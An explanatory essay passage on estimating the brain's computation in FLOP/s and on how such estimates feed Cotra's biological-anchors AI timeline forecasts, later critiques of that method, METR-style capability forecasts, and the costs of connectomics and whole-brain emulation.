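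Landauer's principle limits how many bits the brain can erase per second, which isn't directly a limit on FLOP/s. If the brain did arithmetic as a computer does and overwrote eight bits in each operation, it could manage at most about 8e20 operations a second. But simulating a physical process can take far more operations than the number of bits the process erases. The limit is therefore compatible with Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 1e25 FLOP/s for a simulation that tracks the brain's chemistry, but it makes it hard to believe that the brain's tasks require that much computation. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that they need more FLOP/s than the limit suggests, although he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. In principle, computation that erases nothing could avoid the limit altogether.

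Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 1e5 to 1e8 times this thermodynamic minimum energy per bit. If that ratio held throughout the brain, the brain would process only about 7e13 to 7e16 bits a second.

The energy that cells use for each signal gives a more practical check. Sandberg cites a calculation by Karlheinz Meier in which a spike uses 1e-10 joules and each synaptic transmission uses 1e-14. At 20 watts, the brain could support at most 2e15 synaptic events a second, even if it spent all its energy on them. This is only twice the top of Carlsmith's range for synaptic events and a tenth of Kurzweil's 1999 figure. The calculation does not limit how many FLOP it takes to model each event.

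The brain's energy use also doesn't show how much energy a machine built differently would need. Sandberg points out that a person may take an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, while a computer does it in microseconds because it represents the items far more compactly.

### Counting messages between neurons

Supercomputer engineers measure communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS). The benchmark for this has a computer search a huge random network of points and counts the connections, or edges, it follows each second. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats a spike arriving at a synapse as one traversed edge. It multiplies 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, which gives 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 TEPS for the brain. The best computer in 2014, Sequoia, reached 2.3e13 TEPS.

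To turn this into FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight supercomputers and found that the typical machine had 1.9 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s, or about 530 FLOP per edge. A brain with the same ratio would perform between 9e15 and 3.4e17 FLOP/s.

AI Impacts' FLOP/s estimate provides little independent evidence, although AI Impacts describes communication, the measure it converts to FLOP/s, as a relatively independent way to measure the brain. The estimate starts with almost the same synapse counts and firing rates as Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate, then allows 530 FLOP per event where he allows 1 to 100. The 530 comes from supercomputers, and AI Impacts says it has not investigated whether brains have a similar ratio of FLOP to events.

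The ratio also changes over time, because processor speeds have been growing much faster than the capacity of links between chips. If TEPS grow at the same rate as link capacity, repeating the calculation with machines ten years newer would give an estimate nearly 50 times higher for the same brain.

The TEPS estimate is more useful as it stands, because a computer that simulates every spike has to deliver all those messages. The comparison is still loose, because points in the benchmark's network have 32 connections on average, while neurons have 3,600 to 6,400 by AI Impacts' count.

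### Combining the approaches

The networks fitted to Hay's simulation combine two approaches, since a mechanistic model supplied the data for a black-box fit. In an early version of the work, the seven-layer network ran about 2,000 times faster than the simulation, and Carlsmith based his guess of 1e24 FLOP/s for the simulation on that speed-up. A speed-up on particular hardware is a poor guide to the number of operations, but if the guess is roughly right, Branch-ELM reproduces the cell's output with about a millionth of the simulation's computation.

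This weakens the link between biological detail and the compute needed to run an emulation. Even if researchers can't understand a neuron without modelling its ion channels, they may not have to simulate those channels in the finished emulation. A less compute-intensive replacement will still reproduce any mistakes in the detailed model. Researchers could test for this by putting the replacement cells into a simulated circuit alongside detailed ones and checking whether the circuit still behaves like a real one.

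Another combination takes the wiring from a connectome and estimates the values it doesn't reveal by training the model on a task. In 2024 Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with the measured connections of 64 types of cell in the fruit fly's motion-detecting pathways. They estimated the unknown properties of the individual neurons and synapses by training the network to detect motion in video. The trained network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies of flies, although the team had not fitted it to recordings of neural activity.

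This result suggests that wiring and a task together can make up for much of the missing biological detail. In ordinary black-box models, many different circuits can fit the same recordings, and knowing the wiring rules out most of them. But the method requires a complete wiring diagram and a task that researchers can specify, and they have neither for most of the human brain. Agreement in one visual pathway also doesn't show that simple neurons would be enough for memory or planning.

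### Averaging estimates that differ by a factor of two million

Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that a job needs 1e15 FLOP/s and a 20% chance that it needs 2e21. (This is more pessimistic than Carlsmith, who gives less than 10% to a requirement above 1e21.) There are three common ways to reduce these beliefs to one number:

- The median is 1e15, since more than half of the probability is there.
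- The geometric mean averages the exponents: 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 21.3 = 16.3, or about 2e16.
- The arithmetic mean is 0.8 × 1e15 + 0.2 × 2e21, or about 4e20.

The median suits someone who wants to know when a computer is more likely than not to be big enough. It ignores how much higher the less likely figure is, so it would be the same if the 20% chance were on 1e30 instead of 2e21. It would also jump from 1e15 to 2e21 if the chance of the higher figure rose from 49% to 51%.

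The geometric mean suits questions about time when computing power grows exponentially. If the computing power that a fixed budget buys doubled every two years, going from 1e15 to 2e21 FLOP/s would take about 42 years. A 20% chance of a 42-year wait gives an average wait of 8.4 years, which is also how long it would take to go from 1e15 to the geometric mean of 2e16 FLOP/s. But nobody in this example believes that the job needs 2e16 FLOP/s, and the actual wait would be either zero or about 42 years.

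The arithmetic mean is the right summary for someone who has to pay for however much computing power the job turns out to need. At Carlsmith's 2020 price of $100,000 for 1e15 FLOP/s, the average bill would be $40 billion, though the actual bill would be either $100,000 or $200 billion. The mean doesn't help in deciding how large a machine to build, because a machine of that size, 4e20 FLOP/s, has the same 80% chance of being big enough as one of 1e15 FLOP/s.

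The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the estimate for the unlikely case, so an error in that estimate affects it most. Suppose someone kept the same view of how neurons work, and the same 80% and 20%, but replaced 2e21 with Branch-ELM's 1e18. The median would stay at 1e15, and the geometric mean would fall from about 2e16 to 4e15. The arithmetic mean would fall from 4e20 to 2e17, a factor of 2,000.

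## Using an estimate to forecast AI built by training

Moravec and Kurzweil both used their comparisons of computers with the brain to make dated forecasts. In 1988 Moravec expected a supercomputer to have enough computing power by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Ten years later he predicted that cheap machines would have enough power in the 2020s. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that supercomputers would be powerful enough by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2020. He expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and a machine that could pass for a person in conversation by 2029.

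Moravec's hardware forecast was fairly accurate, judged by his own estimate of the brain's computing power, 1e14 calculations a second. Supercomputers passed that speed in the mid-2000s, and Carlsmith notes that by 2020 a single graphics processor costing about $10,000 could reach it. Kurzweil was too optimistic about cheap machines, since at that price $1,000 bought about 1e13 FLOP/s, a tenth of the lowest figure he gave in 2005.

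No human-level AI appeared in 2010, because nobody had the software. A forecast for AI built by training has to include the compute used to produce the software. For example, the Go program AlphaGo Zero trained on about 5 million games.

### From running compute to training compute

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates when someone could afford to train a transformative model ("TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did). She calculates the compute needed to train it as:

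training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP the model performs for each second of experience. P is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. K × P^α is the number of training examples the model needs, and H is the number of seconds of experience each example takes.

Cotra uses the brain estimate to set F. She starts from about 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain and multiplies by ten, giving F = 1e16, because she expects the designs available in 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than evolution's. She cites as some support a brief comparison by Christiano, who found that human technologies tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts.

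F then determines the number of parameters, P. Common neural networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and Cotra thinks a model working at human speed would run 0.1 to 10 times a second. She uses about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with F = 1e16 would have about 3e14 parameters, roughly as many as the brain has synapses.

Cotra bases α on how the data requirements of existing models grow with their size. She sets it at about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples. Her published results imply that a model with 3e14 parameters would need roughly 3e13 examples, which makes K about 80.

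Cotra was most uncertain about H, which she calls the effective horizon length. A model that learns to predict the next word gets feedback almost immediately. One that learns how to pick up a new skill over several months might need months of simulated experience for every example. Cotra divides the possible values of H into three ranges, with medians of 32 seconds, about 9 hours and about a year. With the shortest median, training takes 1e16 × 32 × 3e13, or about 1e31 FLOP.

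She also shows how easily H can change when a model has to learn skills on many timescales. If a fifth of the training data goes to the shortest skills, a fifth of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take decades, the average horizon is 4.4 years. If the fraction is four-fifths, the average is 15 minutes.

### The six anchors

Cotra calls the estimate from each of her three horizon ranges a neural-network anchor. She adds three more anchors based on other biological quantities, and gives each of the six a probability of being about right for the algorithms of 2020.

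| Anchor | What determines the training compute | Median FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32, with an upward adjustment | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Examples lasting seconds to minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples lasting minutes to days | 3e34 | 30% |
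| Neural network, long horizon | Examples lasting hours to decades | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' brains since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

She gives the remaining 10% to the possibility that training would take more compute than any of the anchors predicts.

The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs before a person reaches peak productivity, which takes about 1e9 seconds, or 32 years. At 1e15 FLOP/s, that is 1e24 FLOP. But AI systems learn much more slowly than people do. By Cotra's count, the language model GPT-3 trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with useful knowledge that a model has to learn, such as what faces look like. Cotra therefore multiplied the anchor by about 1,000, a choice she calls somewhat arbitrary,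 to get a median of 1e27 FLOP.

Cotra's estimate rose to 1e28 FLOP when she accounted for the state of the industry. AlphaStar used about 1e23 FLOP and cost about $1 million to train. Cotra reasoned that if a transformative model needed only slightly more computation, some company would probably have built one already. She therefore gave no probability to requirements below 1e23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 1e23 and 1e27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, but hardly affected the other anchors.

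The genome anchor keeps F at 1e16 but cuts P to 7.5e8, the number of bytes in the human genome. Its training examples each last years, as in the long-horizon anchor. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. She found the anchor more plausible as a rough guide to how much of the training would need such long examples.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplies about 1e16 seconds of animal evolution by 1e25 FLOP/s for all the animals alive at a time, which gives 1e41 FLOP. (*Astral Codex Ten*, a blog discussed below, gives her total as 1e45 instead.) Human brains hardly affect Cotra's total, because she models the average ancestor as a nematode worm performing 10,000 FLOP/s, with 1e21 of them alive at once. That is only about 33 FLOP/s for each of a worm's 302 neurons. Schons's range for simulating a worm, 3e8 to 3e9 operations a second, would raise the anchor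 to between 3e45 and 3e46 FLOP, though that range is probably too high for such a small nervous system.

### From training compute to a date

Nobody could have paid for most of these training runs in 2020. In one of Cotra's examples, 2.7e23 FLOP cost $2.25 million, which is about 1.2e17 FLOP per dollar. At that price, 3e34 FLOP would have cost nearly 3,000 times the world's annual economic output. Her forecast therefore depends on hardware getting cheaper, budgets growing, and algorithms needing less compute for a given result.

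In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander puts the combined growth that Cotra expected at about 3.6-fold a year. Better algorithms accounted for a factor of about 1.3, which leaves about 2.8 for hardware and spending.

Under Cotra's probabilities, the median requirement is about 3e34 FLOP. The largest training runs of 2020 used about 1e23 FLOP. If training compute grew 3.6-fold a year, it would take about 21 years to increase by the necessary factor of 3e11, so this rough calculation gives a median date of 2041. Cotra's own median was later, partly because she limited how much algorithms could improve. For the short-horizon anchor, for example, she assumed that the compute required would halve every three years but fall by no more than a factor of about 100 this century.

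*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives Cotra's main forecast as an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Her chance for 2036 falls to 2% with more conservative inputs and rises to 45% with more aggressive ones. Alexander's 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten, *Biological Anchors*, puts the median slightly later, at 2052. When Cotra released her work in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many of the inputs were still in flux. In August 2022 she moved her own median from 2050 to 2040.

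### How much the brain estimate changes the date

Replacing 1e15 FLOP/s with the seven-layer network estimate of 2e21 FLOP/s multiplies the estimate of the brain's computing power by 2 million. The estimated computation in a lifetime rises by the same factor, from 1e24 to 2e30 FLOP.

A neural-network anchor rises much more, because the brain estimate enters the formula twice. F and P each become 2 million times larger. The larger P increases the number of examples by a factor of (2e6)^0.8, or about 110,000. Multiplied by the increase in F, this raises the anchor by a factor of about 2e11, or more than 11 orders of magnitude.

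The table converts these increases into years, assuming the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold each year. Negative numbers mean an earlier date.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Computation in a lifetime (FLOP) | Change in lifetime anchor | Change in a neural-network anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1e22 | −3 years | −5 years |
| 1e15 | 1e24 | 0 | 0 |
| 1e17 | 1e26 | +3 years | +5 years |
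| 1e18 | 1e27 | +4 years | +8 years |
| 2e21 | 2e30 | +9 years | +16 years |

Moving from the bottom to the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, shifts a neural-network forecast by about ten years. The choice between the seven-layer network and Branch-ELM, which fits the same simulated cell with far less computation, shifts it by another eight.

All the figures in years depend on the growth rate. At the 3.6-fold growth Cotra expected, the last row would be 11 and 20 years. At the factor of 10.7 a year that Alexander now uses for better algorithms and more compute together, it would be 6 and 11. The exponent matters less. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind concluded that a language model's training data should grow in direct proportion to its parameters, which means an exponent of 1. Using 1 instead of 0.8 increases the change of 16 years to 18.

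The table also assumes that growth can continue for as long as the calculation requires, which is doubtful for the largest figures. Growing fivefold a year for sixteen years multiplies compute by 1.5e11. If budgets for a training run could rise from a billion dollars to a trillion, that would provide a factor of only 1,000, and the price of computation would have to fall by a factor of about 150 million to provide the rest. A requirement that high might delay transformative AI by many decades, or make it unaffordable by this route.

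A different assumption makes the table exaggerate the delay. The calculation keeps Cotra's judgement that AI designs are about ten times less efficient than the brain, even when the brain estimate changes by a factor of 2 million. But people can observe what AI systems do with their compute, and those observations don't depend on what neuroscientists conclude about neurons.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and performs about 3.5e11 FLOP for each word or piece of a word. To process three words or pieces a second, roughly a person's reading speed, it needs about 1e12 FLOP/s. If the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s, or 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, GPT-3 performs as much computation as about 100 million neurons. Dividing by Cotra's factor of ten gives 10 million, more than a bee has but fewer than a mouse has. She made a similar comparison in 2020 and found it compatible with what models could do at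 the time.

If the brain estimate is 2e21 FLOP/s, GPT-3 would equal about 50 neurons, or five after the adjustment. The worm C. elegans has 302 neurons, yet GPT-3 writes fluent English. Anyone who adopts this higher estimate should conclude that AI systems use their operations far more efficiently than neurons do, at least for language. They would then have to replace the factor of ten with a small fraction, which would cancel much of the increase in F.

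### What has happened since 2020

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2e25 FLOP for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 5e26 for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. From AlphaStar's 1e23 in 2019 to Grok 4, training compute grew about fourfold a year.

Training GPT-4 therefore took 20 times the computation a human brain does in a lifetime at 1e15 FLOP/s, and training Grok 4 took 500 times that lifetime total. Neither model was transformative in Cotra's sense of being able to raise the world economy's growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

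This rules out the simplest version of the lifetime argument, that a training run of 1e24 FLOP is enough with whatever methods developers have. Cotra never believed that version. Her adjusted medians were 1e27 and 1e28 FLOP, both more than Grok 4 used, and she gave the lifetime anchor only a 5% chance.

Even the adjusted anchor looks doubtful after accounting for better algorithms. Her medians are for 2020 methods. If algorithms have since become three times as efficient each year, the rate Alexander quotes from Epoch AI, then Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP was equivalent to about 1.2e29 FLOP five years earlier. That is about 12 times the lifetime anchor's higher median, though her distribution around it was wide enough to include much larger requirements. It is also within a factor of about 80 of the short-horizon median. These conversions are loose, since an improvement measured on one kind of task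 may be larger or smaller on another.

Passing 1e24 FLOP is much weaker evidence about the brain itself. The lifetime calculation multiplies the brain's running compute by the time a person spends learning, and compares the result with the compute used to train a machine that starts without anything evolution supplied and learns by a different method. A failure could mean that the brain does more than 1e15 FLOP/s or that developers' training methods are much less efficient than a child's learning, and we can't tell which from the total. Carlsmith's conclusion concerns a machine that already has the right software, so a large training run that fails to produce such software doesn't contradict it.

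### Where the forecast went wrong

By 2026, many forecasters thought Cotra's original median of about 2050 was too late. Alexander says most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He thinks she was right about much else, especially in expecting AI to keep improving as developers used more compute.

He bases his diagnosis on John Crox's 2025 assessment of a model Tom Davidson published in 2023, which updates biological anchors to allow for AI speeding up AI research. This addition moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's data and projections. Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and the price of computation, but they had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, while the data suggested 200%. Correcting the inputs raised their combined growth from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold a year and moved Davidson's date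 to 2030.

The low figure for algorithms came mainly from a 2020 paper in which Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't directly optimise for a result that nobody has yet achieved. She also said she had spent less time on this input than on any other main input. According to Alexander, later research showed that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones, and image classification was by then an easy task.

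The difference between 1.3-fold and 3-fold annual improvement in algorithms compounds to a factor of about 4,000 over ten years. In a neural-network anchor, changing the brain estimate by a factor of 100 has the same effect. For a ten-year forecast, the mistake about algorithms therefore mattered as much as moving the estimate from the middle of Carlsmith's mechanistic range to either end, though much less than moving it to 2e21.

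Alexander argues that the choice of anchor hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest anchors nearly cancel out and the medium-horizon anchor alone gives almost the same date. That is a fair account of the median, but the short- and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart, which amounts to 13 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and nearly 7 years at 10.7-fold.

He also treats the short-horizon anchor as refuted, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. This seems to mix up two kinds of horizon. Cotra's H is the length of a training example, whereas the evidence he cites concerns the length of the tasks a trained model can complete. She herself suggested that skills learned on short examples might carry over to longer tasks. Language models do much of their learning by predicting the next word, so their success at tasks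 lasting hours is some evidence for a short effective horizon. But developers have also trained recent models on longer tasks, and it is hard to say how much of the success comes from each kind of training.

Other critics had noticed parts of the problem earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that a complicated-looking model could depend on one or two inputs, and worried most about the assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought algorithms would progress faster than Cotra assumed. He also objected that she used single values instead of ranges for the trends in hardware prices and algorithms, which made the forecast look more certain than it was. According to Alexander, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast.

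### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach in 2021. In his view, brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought Moravec had made this kind of mistake, and that Cotra had repeated it in her more careful forecast.

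He also argued that the computing power a task requires depends on what researchers know. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, he asked readers to imagine building a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo but only 2006 technology. Researchers then were just starting to learn how to train networks with many layers. The extra hardware would probably not have been enough, so a requirement in FLOP means little unless someone also specifies the methods.

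Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique concerned assumptions that Cotra's report explicitly avoids. The report does not predict how developers will build transformative AI, and it treats compute as only one input to a judgement about dates. He also argued, in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, that the method is useful for setting limits on timelines. For example, if even a training run using as much compute as evolution would become affordable within the century, it is hard to be confident that transformative AI will take longer than that.

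The upper limit may be too low. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that evolution needed an environment as well as brains, and simulating one rich enough to select for intelligence would take computation that the anchor leaves out. Leaving out the environment has little effect on the other anchors, because text takes little storage and a simple video game takes little computation to run. The omission matters more for the evolution anchor, and nobody has a good estimate of how much computation an adequate environment would add.

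Cotra's method partly allows for Yudkowsky's point, since her figures apply only to the algorithms of 2020 and she lets the requirement fall over time. It can't allow for a discovery that makes compute a poor measure of progress, though Alexander thinks none had occurred by early 2026. But Yudkowsky had also argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, so dates near 2050 were too late either way. Yudkowsky's view of the date looks closer to the truth than Cotra's, even though existing methods improved faster than she expected and nothing replaced them.

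His objection is stronger against the brain estimate than against compute-based forecasts in general. Alexander's evidence shows that AI has improved fairly predictably with effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), and this evidence does not depend on any measurement of the brain. Forecasters need the brain estimate only to judge how much effective compute transformative AI would take, and no observation can confirm that judgment until such an AI exists.

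### A much higher requirement

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) use a brain estimate but reach the opposite conclusion to Yudkowsky's about timing. By "transformative AGI" they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiply the probabilities of ten steps and get a 0.4% chance that all of them happen by 2043.

One step requires the cost of running the AI to fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person, and they give this a 16% chance. They estimate that the brain performs 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s, and put 80% probability on AI needing between a ten-thousandth of that and 10,000 times that. They also expect the cost-efficiency of hardware to improve no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years.

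Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for the brain is at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's 1e15 and runs up to 1e21, which he thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed. They also estimate what the brain itself does, whereas Carlsmith looks for an amount of computing power that would be enough.

Carlsmith's 2020 price of $100,000 for 1e15 FLOP/s comes to about $3 an hour over four years of continuous use, not counting electricity. At that rate, 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s would cost about $300,000 to $3 million an hour, so prices would have to fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 to meet the $25 target.

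Yet their final figure depends mainly on steps other than the brain estimate. If meeting the cost target were certain, the 0.4% would rise only to 2.5%. They also give a 46% chance that industry can produce enough chips and power, which depends partly on how much computing each AI needs. If that were certain too, the total would be about 5%. The other eight steps account for the remaining doubt, and include inventing the algorithms (60%), finding a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40%) and avoiding delays from regulation (70%) and war (70%). They concede that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to produce low odds, but say they avoided the usual errors by looking for alternative routes and by conditioning each step on the earlier ones.

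### Forecasts that no longer need a brain

Many recent forecasts start from what AI systems can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

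A forecast from such data needs a growth rate and a target. If the horizon is 16 hours and doubles every four months, it will reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, in just over a year. This calculation doesn't need a brain estimate, but the forecaster must judge which horizon to use as the target. The forecasting group AI Futures guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development, though Alexander cautions that the corresponding point on METR's chart might be very different.

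Models descended from Cotra's, such as Davidson's, still use brain estimates to help set how much effective compute transformative AI requires. The estimates may also matter to forecasters who think current methods will stall, since they can't use measured trends to work out how much computing power a different method would need. In a review posted under *Draft report on AI timelines*, a reader compares Cotra's framework to a climate model and argues that people who disagree with her should change its inputs instead of averaging its result with others. For example, someone who thinks data will be the bottleneck can enter a trend for data.

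The same estimates are also used to forecast how many AI systems there will be. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) counts systems with traits such as lasting goals, a stable personality and general intelligence, which make them natural candidates for moral consideration. In one approach, he predicts demand for each kind of use, such as virtual friends or replacements for office workers. In the other, he projects the total capacity of AI chips, assumes that a share of it goes to digital minds, and converts that share into a number of individuals. He concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with uncertainty of several orders of magnitude.

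Converting computing power into a number of digital minds requires an estimate of how much computing one mind takes, and a brain estimate is an obvious candidate. Shiller notes that earlier attempts by Bostrom and Carlsmith to estimate the number of digital minds also counted basic operations. If each mind takes 1e15 FLOP/s, a cluster like Colossus, with a peak of about 1e20 FLOP/s, could run 100,000 minds. At 2e21 FLOP/s, a single mind would need 20 such clusters, and Shiller could hardly maintain his conclusion that computing power is unlikely to limit the number of digital minds.

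## Using an estimate to forecast brain emulation

Unlike training an AI system, emulating a brain requires knowing which of its neurons connect to which. It also requires knowing the rules by which each neuron responds to its inputs and changes with experience. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the discussion forum LessWrong, calls mapping the connections scanning and working out the rules functionalization. Emulation also requires a computer that can run the result, and a FLOP/s estimate describes only this third requirement.

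Computing power is the closest of the three to being available. The State of Brain Emulation Report's *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), which summarises work by Zanichelli and colleagues, lists a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier to better emulations, rather than hardware or algorithms.

### What a mouse connectome would cost

*Scaling up connectomics*, published in 2023 by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, recommends mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse brain as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. Most of the work would be proofreading, in which people correct mistakes made by the programs that trace neurons through microscope images. This might take 100,000 person-years with 2023 technology. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons for Asimov Press, gives Wellcome's costs as $200 million to $300 million for imaging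 and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. Imaging would take twenty electron microscopes about five years, and the whole project could take 17 years.

According to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, proofreading the fruit fly connectome took an estimated 33 person-years, even though software did the initial tracing. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour for each of the fly's 140,000 neurons. Wellcome's total works out at about three hours per mouse neuron. Schons says that a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, the whole mouse brain would take 1.4 million person-years.

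Schons now thinks that researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or $1.40 per neuron. Proofreading alone currently costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. He bases the new figure on three advances:

- Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue to 20 times its normal size, so that ordinary light microscopes can image synapses.
- Protein barcodes, developed by the non-profit E11 Bio, give each neuron its own colour, which makes it easier to follow from one image to the next.
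- PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research, judges whether two fragments joined together would look like a real neuron, and reduces human proofreading about 80-fold.

PATHFINDER alone would not bring the cost of a connectome down to $100 million. An 80-fold reduction would cut Wellcome's proofreading estimate to between $90 million and $260 million, which could still be more than twice that budget. E11 Bio (2024), adapting Wellcome's figures, adds $400 million a year for two years to align the images and trace the neurons by computer. With $300 million for imaging, this comes to $1.1 billion before proofreading. A $100 million connectome therefore requires imaging and computer tracing to become about ten times cheaper, as well as almost no proofreading.

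Nobody has yet shown this on a whole mammalian brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe barcoding as a proof of concept, and the largest piece of mouse brain densely reconstructed so far is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the total. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. In the same essay, Schons puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars and that of later ones in the tens of millions, so his $100 million is best read as an optimistic price for a first attempt.

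For a human brain, he multiplies by about a thousand and gets roughly $100 billion for the first connectome. The LessWrong memo gives a much lower figure of about $4 billion, which would buy 16,000 microscopes at $250,000 each, enough to scan the brain in a year. These microscopes would have to combine the speed of one existing system with the resolution of another. Scanning with the existing high-resolution system would take 900,000 microscope-years. The $4 billion also leaves out tracing and proofreading, on the assumption that advanced AI will do both almost for free. When experts corrected neurons in a cubic millimetre of human cortex, each cell took more than 3.5 hours. At that rate a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, and even an 80-fold reduction would leave nearly two million person-years of work.

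### Learning the rules from structure or from recordings

A connectome doesn't show how strongly a neuron responds to its inputs or how quickly it recovers after a spike. A mechanistic emulation needs such values for every cell, and Schons estimates that even a fairly simple model neuron has 100 to 10,000 of them.

Researchers can collect wiring data from large brains more easily than recordings, because they can image chemically preserved tissue for as long as they like but have to record activity in a living animal. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to start with worms, fish larvae and flies, recording each animal's activity and then mapping the same animal's brain. Researchers would use these paired data to learn how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and molecules, and could then apply what they learned to scans of mammals. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody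 has yet solved how to infer function from structure. If they are right about the order, researchers will need a well-tested emulation of a small brain before they can emulate a human one.

Brains with fewer than a million neurons are the obvious ones to emulate first. The State of Brain Emulation Report summary estimates that such a project would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and says that emulations could arrive within the decade. Schons expects an emulation in three to eight years, most likely of a zebrafish larva. The first project to record a larva and then map its brain has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and proofreading is still under way.

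Sceptics reply that biologists have had the worm's wiring since 1986 and still have no convincing digital worm. Schons blames a lack of neural recordings. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's 300 neurons, for a few minutes, in animals that can't move. In a freely crawling worm, whose head can swing by nearly twice its own width in a second, researchers can follow less than a third of the neurons. This explains why the worm models disappoint, but also shows that having few neurons doesn't guarantee good data.

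A black-box emulation of a whole human brain would need far more recording than a mechanistic one. Measuring every neuron 200 times a second would require about 14 billion measurements a second in a mouse and 17 trillion in a human. The best current method measures a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. According to the summary of the 2025 report, the capacity to collect data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that pace, recording would reach the scale of a whole mouse brain in about 40 years and a human brain in about 85. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to constrain this growth before then. In people, researchers can record single neurons only in clinical settings and from tiny volumes of tissue.

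A mixture of the two approaches looks more practical. Researchers could take the wiring from a scan and fit a black-box model to each type of neuron, using cells grown in a dish. The LessWrong memo suggests something similar for the hardest part of functionalization, learning how synapses and cells change over hours and days. Existing methods of imaging synapses in fine detail destroy the tissue, so nobody can watch the same synapses change across a living brain. Instead, experimenters would grow neurons, stimulate them, preserve them after a set time and measure what had changed. The memo estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many an emulation would need.

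An emulation without these rules could behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. One with slightly wrong rules might fail less obviously. The memo notes that drugs such as benzodiazepines impair memory through a small chemical change, and suggests that an inaccurate emulation would drift away from the original person much as someone on long-term medication might.

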